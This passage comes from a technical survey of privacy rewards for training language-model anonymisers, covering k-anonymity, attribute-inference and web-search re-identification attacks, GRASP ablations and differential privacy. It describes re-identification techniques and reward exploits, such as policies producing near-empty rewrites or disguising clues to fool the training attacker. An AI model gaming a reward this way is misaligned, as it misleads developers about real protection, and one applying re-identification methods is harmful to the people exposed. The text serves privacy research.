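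The neighbour still learns about the transplant, because all three women in group A had one. This is a homogeneity attack, and it results in the same attribute disclosure as the three women's notes in the first section. *ℓ-diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, uses it to show that a k-anonymous table can expose sensitive facts. The paper also describes a background-knowledge attack, in which the attacker uses prior knowledge to rule out some possibilities. For example, a colleague who knows that a man in group B has just passed a pilot's medical examination can rule out heart disease and conclude that the man had influenza.

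Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. One version measures this with entropy. If $p_s$ is the share of a group's records with condition $s$, the group passes when

$$-\sum_s p_s \log p_s \ge \log \ell$$

For group B, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the left side equals log 1.89, just below the log 2 required for ℓ = 2. Group A has only one value, so its left side equals log 1, the lowest possible result, and it fails too.

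A group can pass this test and still reveal a lot. Its three conditions might all be kidney diseases. Or suppose that 1% of the patients in a table have some infection, but half of one group do. That group is 2-diverse, but anyone who knows that a person is in it can raise their estimate of that person's chance of being infected from 1% to 50%. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) proposed a stricter rule in *t-Closeness*, requiring the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

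Each stricter rule makes the data coarser. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) reports the average group size in census data on 70,187 people. With k = 10 it was 45. Requiring ℓ = 5 as well raised it to about 450, and requiring t = 0.4 instead raised it to nearly 1,300.

### Combining releases

Ganta and colleagues mainly studied what happens when two organisations publish data about the same people. In their example, Alice is 28 and has visited two hospitals, and her employer knows this. One hospital's table is 4-anonymous and the other's is 6-anonymous, so her employer finds four records that could be hers in the first and six in the second. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the two tables together reveal her diagnosis even though each met its own anonymity standard.

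To see how often this would happen, the researchers drew two overlapping samples from each of two census datasets, made each sample 5-anonymous, and treated occupation as the secret. Combining the samples left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the people who were in both samples of one dataset, and about 60% in the other. Using ℓ-diversity or t-closeness reduced the damage but left a considerable share of people exposed. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the target is in both releases and can find the target's group in each.

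A similar failure occurred in real data that Harvard and MIT published about 476,532 students on their online course platform, EdX. The universities made the data 5-anonymous separately for each of 17 sets of quasi-identifiers. Sixteen sets each combined a student's gender, birth year and country with their enrolment and number of forum posts in one course. The other set was the list of courses the student had enrolled in. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. After allowing for possible matches with students who had left their gender or birth year blank, 9,125 (1.9%) were still unique.

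Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 students who were easy to tell apart by the certificates they had earned, and matched three of them to profiles. His ethics board had told him not to contact anyone, so he could not confirm the matches with the students, but he was 90% to 95% confident in them. Each match revealed that the student had failed to complete a course. Three matches is a small number, but the result is harder to dismiss than the attacks on barely protected data that El Emam and colleagues criticised, because experts had prepared this data to comply with US education privacy law.

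Cohen also found a way to undo some of the generalisation using only the published table. Suppose two records form a group and the table hides whether each person is old. A program that generalises no more than it must would have left "old" if both people were old, and "not old" if neither was, so a reader can infer that exactly one of them is old. Cohen proved that for some kinds of data this reasoning recovers a large part of what the table hides, even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. In that case ℓ-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, so the attack defeats them too. However, he had to construct suitable data for the proofs, and as far as he knows no common software guarantees to generalise as little as possible, so it isn't clear how often the attack would work in practice.

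The problem of combined releases affects a reward that scores one output at a time. Suppose Keller uses a chatbot through a system like PAPILLON. One rewritten prompt mentions a woman who runs a bakery, which fits about 40 people in her region. A later one mentions a 34-year-old woman, which fits 1,250. Each prompt looks acceptable, but the company that runs the chatbot can see that both came from the same account. Together, the two descriptions fit Keller and, on average, 0.5 other people.

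### Estimating k from prose

A single hospital note has no columns to generalise and no other records to compare it with. An estimator for prose therefore has to find the identifying details itself and count the people in a population who match them, instead of counting rows in a table. That count is the matching population from the second section.

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRANCH, a method that uses a language model to estimate the number of matching people. The model orders the personal details to suit the available statistics and identifies which of them depend on each other. It then turns each detail into a question about a population and answers the questions from what it learned in training. A program multiplies the resulting numbers.

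For the baker, the questions might be how many people live in the region, what share of them are women, what share of those women are 34, and what share of 34-year-old women run a bakery. The last question is limited to 34-year-old women because age, sex and trade are not independent. Zheng and colleagues found that models reasoning step by step without BRANCH sometimes ignored such connections. One model used a 10% rate of social anxiety for an autistic user, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

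The researchers tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations for which two annotators had worked out reference values of k by hand. As a check, the annotators also estimated the sizes of 100 groups with known populations, with an average error of about 22%. Using OpenAI's o3-mini as the language model, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the reference value 72.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the same model reasoning step by step.

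A factor of five is a wide margin when k is small, where errors matter most, because an estimate of 5 counts as agreeing with a true k of 1. In about 12% of cases, BRANCH overestimated k by more than that factor, which made the text look safer than it was. These figures also exclude errors in finding personal details, because the researchers gave the model the correct list for each text. A deployed system would have to find the details itself and would miss some.

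A developer could have a person check the posts for which repeated runs give widely different estimates. When the researchers ran the whole method five times with another model, GPT-4o, the average estimate was within a factor of five for 86% of the posts on which the runs mostly agreed, but for only 49% of those on which they varied widely.

Zheng and colleagues explain that an estimate of k = 1 means that someone who already knew all the facts in the post, perhaps a close friend, could tell who wrote it. It doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could, because no public database lists most of those facts.

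### PAPILLON with a k score

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, put an estimate of this kind into PAPILLON, which all three had helped to create. They used a simplified version of BRANCH to estimate k for each rewritten prompt and scored it as

$$\frac{\log_2 k}{\log_2 400{,}000{,}000}$$

The estimator defaults to 400 million, their figure for the number of English speakers, when it has too little information to use a smaller population.

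| People who fit (k) | Score | Chance of naming the right one at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.70 | 0.0001% |
| 400 million | 1 | practically 0 |

The score gives most of its reward for improvements that nobody needs. A rewrite that raises k from 1 to 5 cuts the attacker's chance of identifying the person from certainty to one in five, but earns only 0.08. Raising k from 1 million to 400 million earns 0.30 and makes no practical difference.

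The logarithm is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues adopted it because dividing k by 400 million would give almost the same score, practically zero, to a prompt that fits 1,000 people and one that fits 100,000. The logarithm also corresponds to the bits of information an attacker still lacks. But the scale's maximum is too high. If the score reached its maximum at 1,000 people, going from 1 to 5 would earn 0.23.

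The researchers used the score to tune PAPILLON's instructions without changing the models. The objective combined answer quality, proper form of the prompt and the k score. It did not include leakage, which they measured afterwards. They tuned on 166 real queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, and tested on different ones. All the figures below are out of 100.

| Local model | Answer quality | Leakage | k score |
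|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 → 48.1 | 44.5 → 33.3 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 → 82.8 | 24.9 → 35.8 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 26.9 → 45.6 | 55.0 → 62.1 | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47.5 → 64.8 | 54.4 → 63.0 | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 → 79.7 | 35.1 → 66.5 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

Leakage fell sharply for one model, fell somewhat for another and rose for the other four. For Qwen-2.5-7B it nearly doubled, and the answers got worse. These results don't show that k fails as an objective, because the k score hardly moved. Five of the six models started above 93, with little room to improve, so the tuning probably responded mostly to answer quality, as the researchers themselves suggest. They report no version tuned without the k term, so its contribution is unknown.

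The high scores are themselves suspicious. After tuning, the prompts from Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 89.4, the score of a prompt that fits about 49 million people, even though they still contained two thirds of the users' listed private items. Some prompts could identify a person despite that average, which would be much the same if about 11 in every 100 prompts singled out one person and the rest revealed nothing.

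The fallback may explain some of it. Li and colleagues think that many rewritten prompts either disclosed nothing or contained details for which the estimator found no statistics, so it used the full 400 million. If so, a detail too unusual for anyone to have counted could get the same score as one that everyone shares. Tuning a few instructions may not exploit this much, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same score could learn to produce such details. The researchers have not yet measured how often the fallback occurs.

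They also did not calibrate the estimates against real population statistics. In their one check, prompts with more personal items tended to get lower values of k, but they point out that this follows from how the estimator works. They argue that the estimator at least errs toward caution, because treating details as independent usually makes k too low. That is true when the details tend to occur together, as autism and social anxiety do. When they tend not to, as with women and bakeries in the earlier example, the estimate is too high and the text looks safer than it is.

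### Scoring the baker

The three rewrites from the third section show what even a perfectly accurate count would change. The table gives each rewrite's k score twice, first for an attacker who knows the region of 200,000 people, and then for an estimator that assumes 400 million people when the text names no place. As before, the score considers only the baker's sex, age and trade.

| Rewrite | Entity reward | k score, region | k score, 400 million |
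|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 who runs a bakery, with the fall and the transplant | 1 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Patient at Northfield General, with the fall | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Patient, with the fall | 1 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The count ranks the bakery version last in both columns, whereas the entity reward ranked it joint first. The count is an improvement because it measures something much closer to the risk.

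It doesn't change what the policy would learn, however. Adding the earlier utility scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 to the regional column gives totals of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70, so training would still favour the bakery version, which identifies her. With 400 million people the totals are 1.15, 0.80 and 1.09, and the bakery version still scores highest. The margins are small, and other utility scores would reverse them, but a little extra detail should not outweigh the privacy term when the text fits only one or two people.

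A score that reached its maximum at 1,000 people would fix the regional case. The totals would become 0.86, 1.40 and 1.30, and the bakery version would come last. But if the estimator used a population of 400 million, about 1,000 people would be 34-year-old women who run bakeries. The bakery version would then get the maximum privacy score and win easily, with a total of 1.80.

Counting the transplant as well would make an even larger difference. The expected number of other people who fit would fall from 1,000 to 0.02, even among 400 million people, and the bakery version would score 0. Counting it is right if the attacker might be an old schoolfriend, but far too cautious if the attacker is a stranger with a business register. The text is the same in both cases, so an estimator that uses only the text can't determine which number to use.

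## Would rewarding a model for defeating an attacker work better?

Another way to train a rewriter is to have a second model attack each rewrite. The attacker reads the text and guesses facts about the person, such as their age or job, and the rewriter gets a higher reward when the guesses are wrong. This method doesn't require a list of strings or population estimates, and keeping the bakery lowers the reward once the attacker uses it to guess correctly.

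### From attack to defence

The idea began with an attack by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). In *Beyond Memorization*, they collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes of the users: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They asked nine language models to guess the same attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. One user had complained about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The comment names no place, so an entity detector would have left it unchanged.

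*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) turns the attack into a defence called adversarial anonymisation. One model guesses the attributes from a text, and a second model uses those guesses to rewrite the revealing parts. They repeat this until the first model can no longer guess anything or a set number of rounds has passed. After three rounds, the share of attributes guessed correctly fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

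They also argue that the attacker's success is a better measure than a count of removed items. In their example, a commenter was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A tool that removes only one of those details gets about half marks for removal but no marks under the attack-based measure, because the other detail still reveals the commenter's age.

This loop works best with a powerful model, which usually means sending the private text to an outside company. Later projects therefore trained small models that can run on the user's own machine. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) recorded GPT-4o running the loop and trained a small model, SEAL, to imitate its better rewrites. Azure's entity remover left the comment "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" unchanged, while SEAL rewrote it as "Figuring things out like they're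 puzzles to be solved!", which no longer suggests a programmer.

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, put the attacker into a reinforcement learning reward. For a rewrite $y$ of a text $x$ whose author has the attribute $a$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathbf{1}[\text{attacker's guess} = a]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,U(x,y)$$

where $U$ measures how closely the rewrite resembles the original. On 200 test texts, the attacker's first guess was wrong for 63.7% of attributes, compared with 39.1% after Azure's entity remover. But the model had already reached 62.6% by imitating good rewrites, before any reinforcement learning. The result is decent evidence for training on attacks and very thin evidence for this reward.

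### How GRASP scores a rewrite

*GRASP* uses a more elaborate reward and tests its parts separately. It reuses SEAL's data, which comes from SynthPAI, a collection of comments a language model wrote for 300 invented people. An 8-billion-parameter model first learns three tasks from GPT-4o's recorded outputs: rewriting a text, guessing attributes from it and judging its utility. One copy then stays fixed as the attacker and judge, while another is trained as the policy.

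Write $P$ for the attributes the attacker tries to guess, $P'$ for those on which it makes a confident guess, and $\bar{c}$ for its average confidence in those guesses. A guess counts whether it is right or wrong. The privacy part of the reward is

$$r_p = 0.7\left(1 - \frac{|P'|}{|P|}\right) + 0.3\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

If the attacker makes no confident guess, $r_p$ is 1. The utility part, $r_u$, is the average of three scores from 0 to 1, for readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content. The full reward is

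$$R = \begin{cases} 0.9\,r_p + 0.1\,r_u & \text{if } r_u \ge 0.55 \text{ and the length is acceptable} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An acceptable rewrite has between half and twice as many words as the original. The policy generates eight rewrites of each text, and GRPO compares their rewards as the first section described. A further penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the fixed copy. Training makes one pass through 5,000 prompts. Afterwards, the model can attack and rewrite its own output for several rounds, and the user decides when to stop.

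Applied to the baker's note, this reward ranks the rewrites very differently from an entity count. Suppose the attacker tries to guess her age, sex, occupation and location. Besides the three earlier rewrites, the policy now produces a fourth:

> An adult was admitted to hospital after a fall at work. The patient had received a kidney transplant at the age of 19.

The original has 29 words, so a rewrite needs at least 15. The table assumes that the attacker is 90% confident in each guess, that every rewrite is perfectly readable and contains no invented details, and that the rewrites preserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 of the meaning, from top to bottom.

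| Rewrite | Words | Confident guesses | Entity reward | GRASP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 who runs a bakery, with the fall and the transplant | 22 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Adult, with the fall and the transplant | 23 | none | 1 | 0.99 |
| Patient at Northfield General, with the fall | 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Patient, with the fall | 7 | none | 1 | −1 |

The attack-based reward improves on the entity count by separating the first two rewrites, so training would now move away from the bakery version. But the two rewrites that fit thousands of patients get the worst possible score because they are short. A policy that sampled only the first, third and fourth rewrites would therefore still learn to write about the bakery.

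The winning rewrite isn't safe either, because it still mentions her transplant. The transplant is not one of the eight attributes, but it could identify her to an old schoolfriend.

Loss of meaning alone also can't take a rewrite below the utility floor of 0.55. A readable rewrite that invents nothing scores (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67, even if it preserves none of the original meaning.

### Against a commercial entity remover

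*GRASP* tests its rewrites with a stronger attacker, Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The main test set has 723 comments by 25 invented people who do not appear in the training data. The hard set has 500 texts that convey the same kinds of facts through hints spread across a story. Accuracy in the table is the share of attributes that GLM-5 guessed correctly, so lower is better. The "loop" is Staab and colleagues' method, run here with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

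| Method | Main: accuracy | Main: utility | Main: meaning kept | Hard: accuracy | Hard: utility | Hard: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.620 | 1 | 1 | 0.781 | 1 | 1 |
| Azure | 0.610 | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.734 | 0.916 | 0.898 |
| Loop with Claude | 0.365 | 0.880 | 0.755 | 0.454 | 0.879 | 0.678 |
| SEAL, most private | 0.244 | 0.698 | 0.474 | 0.369 | 0.727 | 0.449 |
| GRASP, best balance | 0.260 | 0.815 | 0.609 | 0.379 | 0.780 | 0.483 |
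| GRASP, most private | 0.195 | 0.683 | 0.421 | 0.332 | 0.706 | 0.360 |

Azure's entity remover made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues found much the same when they used GPT-4 as the attacker. Azure's tool lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 0.625 to 0.587 on the main set and from 0.846 to 0.774 on the hard one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Azure, because casual comments contain few names to remove. The entity-removal formula gives 0 ÷ 0 for one comment, "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", and a developer who treated that as complete removal would give the maximum reward for leaving it unchanged. Azure did better on location, where names matter more, cutting GLM-5's accuracy from 0.470 to 0.362. It would presumably do better still on a hospital note full of names and dates.

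GRASP gains privacy by losing much of the text's meaning. Its utility of about 0.7 at the most private setting is an average that includes readability, which stayed near 1. The score for preserved meaning fell to 0.421 on the main set and 0.360 on the hard one. After five rounds, the comment about rent had become "It can be expensive to find a place to live", which is no longer about the writer. That may be acceptable in a forum post, but it removes the data that a researcher studying household budgets would need.

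The paper scores the trade-off as the relative fall in accuracy minus the relative loss of utility. On the main set, GRASP's best score was 0.396, ahead of SEAL's 0.368 and Claude's 0.292. On the hard set it scored 0.294, slightly behind the loop with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.301) and with Claude (0.299). On difficult texts, GRASP can hide more than those systems without sending the text to an outside company, but its trade-off is no better.

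The averages also combine very different results for different attributes. At the most private setting on the main set, accuracy on location fell to 0.050, while accuracy on income fell only from 0.561 to 0.536. Accuracy on place of birth rose from 0.321 to 0.500, probably because so few comments reveal a place of birth that a handful of guesses can change the score substantially.

### What happens when parts of the reward are missing

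*GRASP* also reports ablations, which are training runs with one part of the method removed or changed. Its summary compares each version at the round with its best overall score, so some comparisons are between one version's second round and another's third. The following table uses the third round for every version.

| Version | Main: accuracy | Main: utility | Hard: accuracy | Hard: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
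| Full reward | 0.234 | 0.730 | 0.377 | 0.773 |
| No confidence term | 0.643 | 0.991 | 0.773 | 0.996 |
| Pays only for wrong guesses | 0.252 | 0.753 | 0.395 | 0.779 |
| No utility floor | 0.215 | 0.650 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 0.388 | 0.905 | 0.564 | 0.917 |

Removing the confidence term had by far the largest effect. The policy stopped hiding anything, and the attacker did about as well as on the original texts. According to the paper, a bare count of exposed attributes often gives all eight rewrites the same privacy score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

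GRPO's formula may explain why the policy became worse than plain imitation instead of simply failing to improve. If the eight privacy scores are equal, only utility differs. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so even tiny differences in utility become full-sized advantages. The policy then learns to copy the original, which has perfect utility. An entity count could fail in the same way whenever all the rewrites in a group keep the same number of entities.

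Without the utility floor, the policy hid more but preserved less useful content. On the hard set, accuracy fell to 0.313, but utility fell to 0.677. *Need to Know* found the same over-deletion when it removed its own reward for relevant details. The case for the floor is mixed, though. On the main set, the version without it had a better trade-off after one round (0.376) than the full version had after any of its first three (0.353 at best). On the hard set, the full version did better, 0.290 to 0.276.

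GRASP reports a related failure. Without a length limit, the policy learned to produce nearly empty rewrites, which leak nothing. The ablations don't include a run without that limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Removing a fact or disguising it

A reward given only for wrong guesses, like AgentStealth's, can favor text that still contains the secret. Suppose the policy replaces "runs a bakery" with "has her ovens on by four every morning". If the training attacker guesses that she is a potter, the policy gets the reward, but a better attacker would still infer that she is a baker.

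*GRASP* counts every confident guess to prevent this, and says that rewarding only wrong guesses led its policy to disguise clues that the stronger attacker then recovered. Its summary gives an accuracy of 0.430 on the hard set for the version that rewards only wrong guesses and 0.377 for the full reward, but it takes the 0.430 from the second round and the 0.377 from the third. In the second round, the wrong-guess version scored 0.430 and the full reward 0.436. In the third, they scored 0.395 and 0.377. The explanation is plausible, but a gap of 0.02 in one training run is weak support for it.

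The policy could also write something false. If it turned the baker into a 52-year-old man, even an excellent attacker would guess wrong. GRASP's reward discourages this, because it penalizes a confident wrong guess as much as a right one and the judge marks down invented content. But GRASP's evaluation can't detect such falsehoods, because GLM-5's accuracy falls equally whether a rewrite misleads GLM-5 or gives it no information.

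This is a practical concern because, on the main set at GRASP's most private setting, GLM-5 got the writer's sex right only 25% of the time. An attacker who always answers should be right about half the time on a text that reveals nothing, so either GLM-5 often gave no answer or some rewrites pointed to the wrong sex.

*Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal et al., PoPETs 2026) measures the difference between private and deceptive text. It defines a text as private if the attacker is both inaccurate and unsure, and as deceptive if the attacker is wrong but confident. In one example, a rewriter swaps a male emoji for a female one in a man's post. An advertiser or employer who acts on the false inference that he is a woman could still harm him.

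Their measure of confidence starts from what an attacker could guess from the topic alone. For each of $K$ topics, $H_t$ is the attacker's uncertainty in bits before reading the text, and $C_t$ is its average confidence after reading it:

$$\text{confidence boost} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(H_t + \log_2 C_t\right)$$

A second measure, leakage, uses the attacker's accuracy in place of $C_t$. Rewriting a text doesn't change $H_t$, so a drop of one bit in either measure means that confidence, or accuracy in the case of leakage, has halved on a typical topic.

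Paudel and colleagues asked three models to rewrite synthetic Reddit comments, once to hide an attribute and once to mislead the reader about it. When Meta's Llama 3.3 hid the writer's sex, leakage fell by 0.45 bits and the confidence boost by 0.23 bits, so accuracy fell by about 27% and confidence by about 15%. When it tried to mislead, accuracy fell by about 63% and confidence by only 1%. A reward for wrong guesses would be much higher for the misleading rewrites.

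The study doesn't establish that rewriters often deceive by accident. When the researchers asked the models to hide attributes, the attacker's accuracy and confidence both fell significantly for every model and attribute tested. The researchers also interpret some results as showing that deception made the attacker more confident, but their tests show only that its confidence did not fall significantly. The confidence scores were also self-reported by the attacking model, so they may not reflect how often it is right. The study still shows that accuracy alone can't distinguish hiding from lying, so an evaluation needs to record confidence as well.

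### Faults that remain

An attribute list is better than an entity list because it covers facts instead of strings. The attacker can still infer the occupation however the policy rewords the mention of the bakery. But somebody has to choose the list, and GRASP covers only Staab and colleagues' eight attributes, which leave out much of what hospital patients want to keep private. The GRASP paper says that adding health and political views would require new data and retraining.

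The reward also gives every attribute the same weight, just as the earlier one did with entities. Hiding Keller's sex earns as much reward as hiding her trade, although her trade does far more to single her out. Guessing an attribute is also different from identifying a person. GRASP's reward pushed the policy to erase the comment about the paycheck, even though millions of people spend most of their pay on rent and the comment was unlikely to reveal its author.

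Paudel and colleagues point out that models associate topics with groups of people, such as sport with men, so some guesses don't depend on anything the writer disclosed. A reward that penalises every confident guess favours removing the topic itself, which loses a lot of meaning and protects nobody in particular.

GRASP scores one text at a time, whereas the attack in *Beyond Memorization* used everything a user had posted, about 11 comments on average. Putting an attacker in the reward therefore doesn't solve the problem of combined releases unless the attacker sees the other texts too.

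The measurements also have weaknesses, because language models both wrote the comments and scored the rewrites for privacy and utility. When GRASP repeated the scoring with two other judges, it still scored better overall than SEAL, but the absolute scores varied considerably. In the third round on the main set, utility was 0.721, 0.767 and 0.611 across the three judges. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than any single score.

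### Attackers that search the web

A more realistic test is whether an agent with a search engine can name the person. Li, Wen and Li (2026) ran this test on 53 of the Anthropic interviews in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They chose interviews for which an earlier attack had found either the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

Their system, AURA, uses a search agent to read the original interview once and look for details that could identify the person. AURA adds these to the usual eight attributes it protects. It then runs Staab and colleagues' loop until the guesses stop or it reaches a set number of rounds. A program compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. A model proposes several sets of replacements for those passages alone, and AURA picks one by checking first for leaks and then for lost content.

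The table shows how many of the 53 interviewees each attacker could still identify. Utility is the share of 4,758 items that a judge could still recover. Each item pairs a fact about an interviewee with something they said. The loop and both versions of AURA shown here used GPT-4.1.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an entity remover | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
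| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with the agent's list | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

Attacking the text during rewriting protected far more people than removing entities did. With the eight attributes alone, AURA did about as well as the older loop. Adding the agent's list at least halved the number of people each attacker identified, with almost no further loss of utility. This is good evidence that the fixed list was a large part of the remaining problem. AURA also did well with open Qwen models, leaving between 0 and 7 people identifiable when none of the three attackers had helped to draw up the list.

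The numbers are small, and they cover people whom an earlier attack had already found. Utility was also more than 20 points lower than with Presidio. Telling a model to anonymise the interview was a fairly strong alternative, leaving 11 to 18 people identifiable with utility of 87.0%. A longer instruction that also listed what to preserve left 23 to 33 people identifiable.

AURA uses its attacks to choose between rewrites and doesn't train a policy on them. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to run a search agent at every step of rewriting, and training would need many more runs. With GRASP's 5,000 prompts and eight rewrites of each, it would take 40,000 attacks. Li's earlier attack on these interviews cost 50 cents or less per run, so at that price the total would be up to $20,000. A large AI company could afford that, but no published study has trained a rewriter this way.

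Such a reward would still be only as good as its attacker. GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 people from the Presidio texts, while GPT-5.1 identified 26. Gemini identified nobody from the interviews that AURA rewrote with the agent's list, but GPT-5.4-mini identified six people, so a developer who tested only with Gemini would have reported perfect protection. Li and colleagues warn that stronger models may expose people whom today's attackers miss, and a hospital or company can't recall a text once others have copied it.

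## What can differential privacy promise about model outputs?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a procedure. This mathematical guarantee holds regardless of who the attacker is or what they already know, unlike the results of a test against today's attackers. Computer scientists developed differential privacy for publishing statistics about large groups, and it suits some uses of language models much better than others.

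### An aim that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this aim. In her example, an attacker knows only that a woman called Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can calculate Gross's height, even if she was never in the database.

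The general proof uses a hint that links a secret to something the release will reveal. Suppose Northfield General is about to publish the number of people it treated after falls last year. Someone who knows both that number and Maria Keller's history tells an attacker that if the number is even, she has had a transplant, and if it is odd, she has not. The attacker can't predict whether the number will be even, so the hint is useless until the number is published. The number is harmless by itself, but combined with the hint it reveals her transplant.

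*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) extends the argument to releases that contain limited random errors. Dwork and Naor admit that the attacker in the proof is "arguably contrived", but the problem remains for any release from which people learn something they didn't know. A program that always outputs a blank page avoids the problem but is useless.

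Dwork therefore replaced the absolute aim with a relative one. Any given disclosure should be almost equally likely whether or not a person's data is included. The Lithuanian average would expose Gross even if she were not measured, so including her data adds almost nothing to her risk.

### The definition

Take a procedure $M$ that involves some randomness, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $S$,

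$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance δ, such as 1 in 100,000. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many people from the Ashby area are on its transplant register. The count is 40 with Keller and 39 without her. Before publishing, a program adds a random whole number $z$, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. With ε = 1, it adds 0 about 46% of the time, and +1 and −1 about 17% of the time each. So the chance that the published figure is 40 is about 46% if Keller is on the register and 17% if she isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is $e$, or about 2.7, which is exactly the limit.

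This also limits what an attacker can conclude. When δ is 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after seeing the output} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that Keller is on the register starts with odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise at most to 2.7 to 99, a probability of only about 2.7%.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
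|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

These are ceilings. They hold even for an attacker who knows every record except Keller's, and a real attacker may learn far less.

### How budgets add up

If the hospital publishes ten figures about the same patients, each at ε = 1, the budgets add up to 10 and the ceiling for Keller rises from 2.7% to 99.6%. Researchers call this addition rule composition, and more refined accounting often gives a somewhat lower total. With this rule, the publisher can calculate the worst case for the combined release in advance. That is an advantage over k-anonymity, where two tables that each meet the standard can jointly reveal a diagnosis.

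Anyone can edit, translate or summarise the output of a differentially private procedure without weakening its privacy guarantee, provided they don't use the private data to do so. This is the post-processing rule, and many systems that use language models depend on it.

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose Keller has ten notes in a dataset, and the guarantee covers a single note at ε = 1. Removing each note can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e$, so removing all ten can change it by up to $e^{10}$, and the budget for Keller as a person is 10. If the guarantee instead covers a single word at ε = 1, the budget for her 29-word hospital note is 29. Studies report all of these budgets as ε, although ε = 8 per patient is a far stronger guarantee than ε = 8 per word.

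### Why nobody can score it from one output

An entity-removal reward is computed from only a source and an output. These don't show whether the procedure is differentially private, because that depends on how likely the procedure was to produce the same output from different data.

A program that prints "Maria Keller" whatever its input satisfies the definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because nobody's record affects what it prints. (The programmer must not have picked the name by looking through the records, because that choice would then be part of the procedure.)

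Suppose a rewriter always turns Keller's note into "A patient was treated after a fall", one of the safest rewrites in the earlier tables. When the private data is a single note, the definition has to hold for any two possible notes. If the rewriter always turns another patient's note into "A patient was treated for a burn", the sentence about the fall has probability 1 with Keller's note and 0 with the other, which no finite ε allows. The rewriter therefore violates the definition, even though its output contains no entities and fits thousands of people.

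A claimed ε has to be proved from the design of the procedure. A developer could run the procedure many times on neighbouring datasets and compare the outputs, and a large enough difference would disprove the claim. A small difference would not confirm it, because the worst output may be rare and the worst pair of datasets may not have been tested.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers often sample several outputs and keep the one that scores best. Under the post-processing rule, this selection adds no privacy loss if the score depends only on the outputs, but if the score also depends on private data, the choice itself reveals something about that data.

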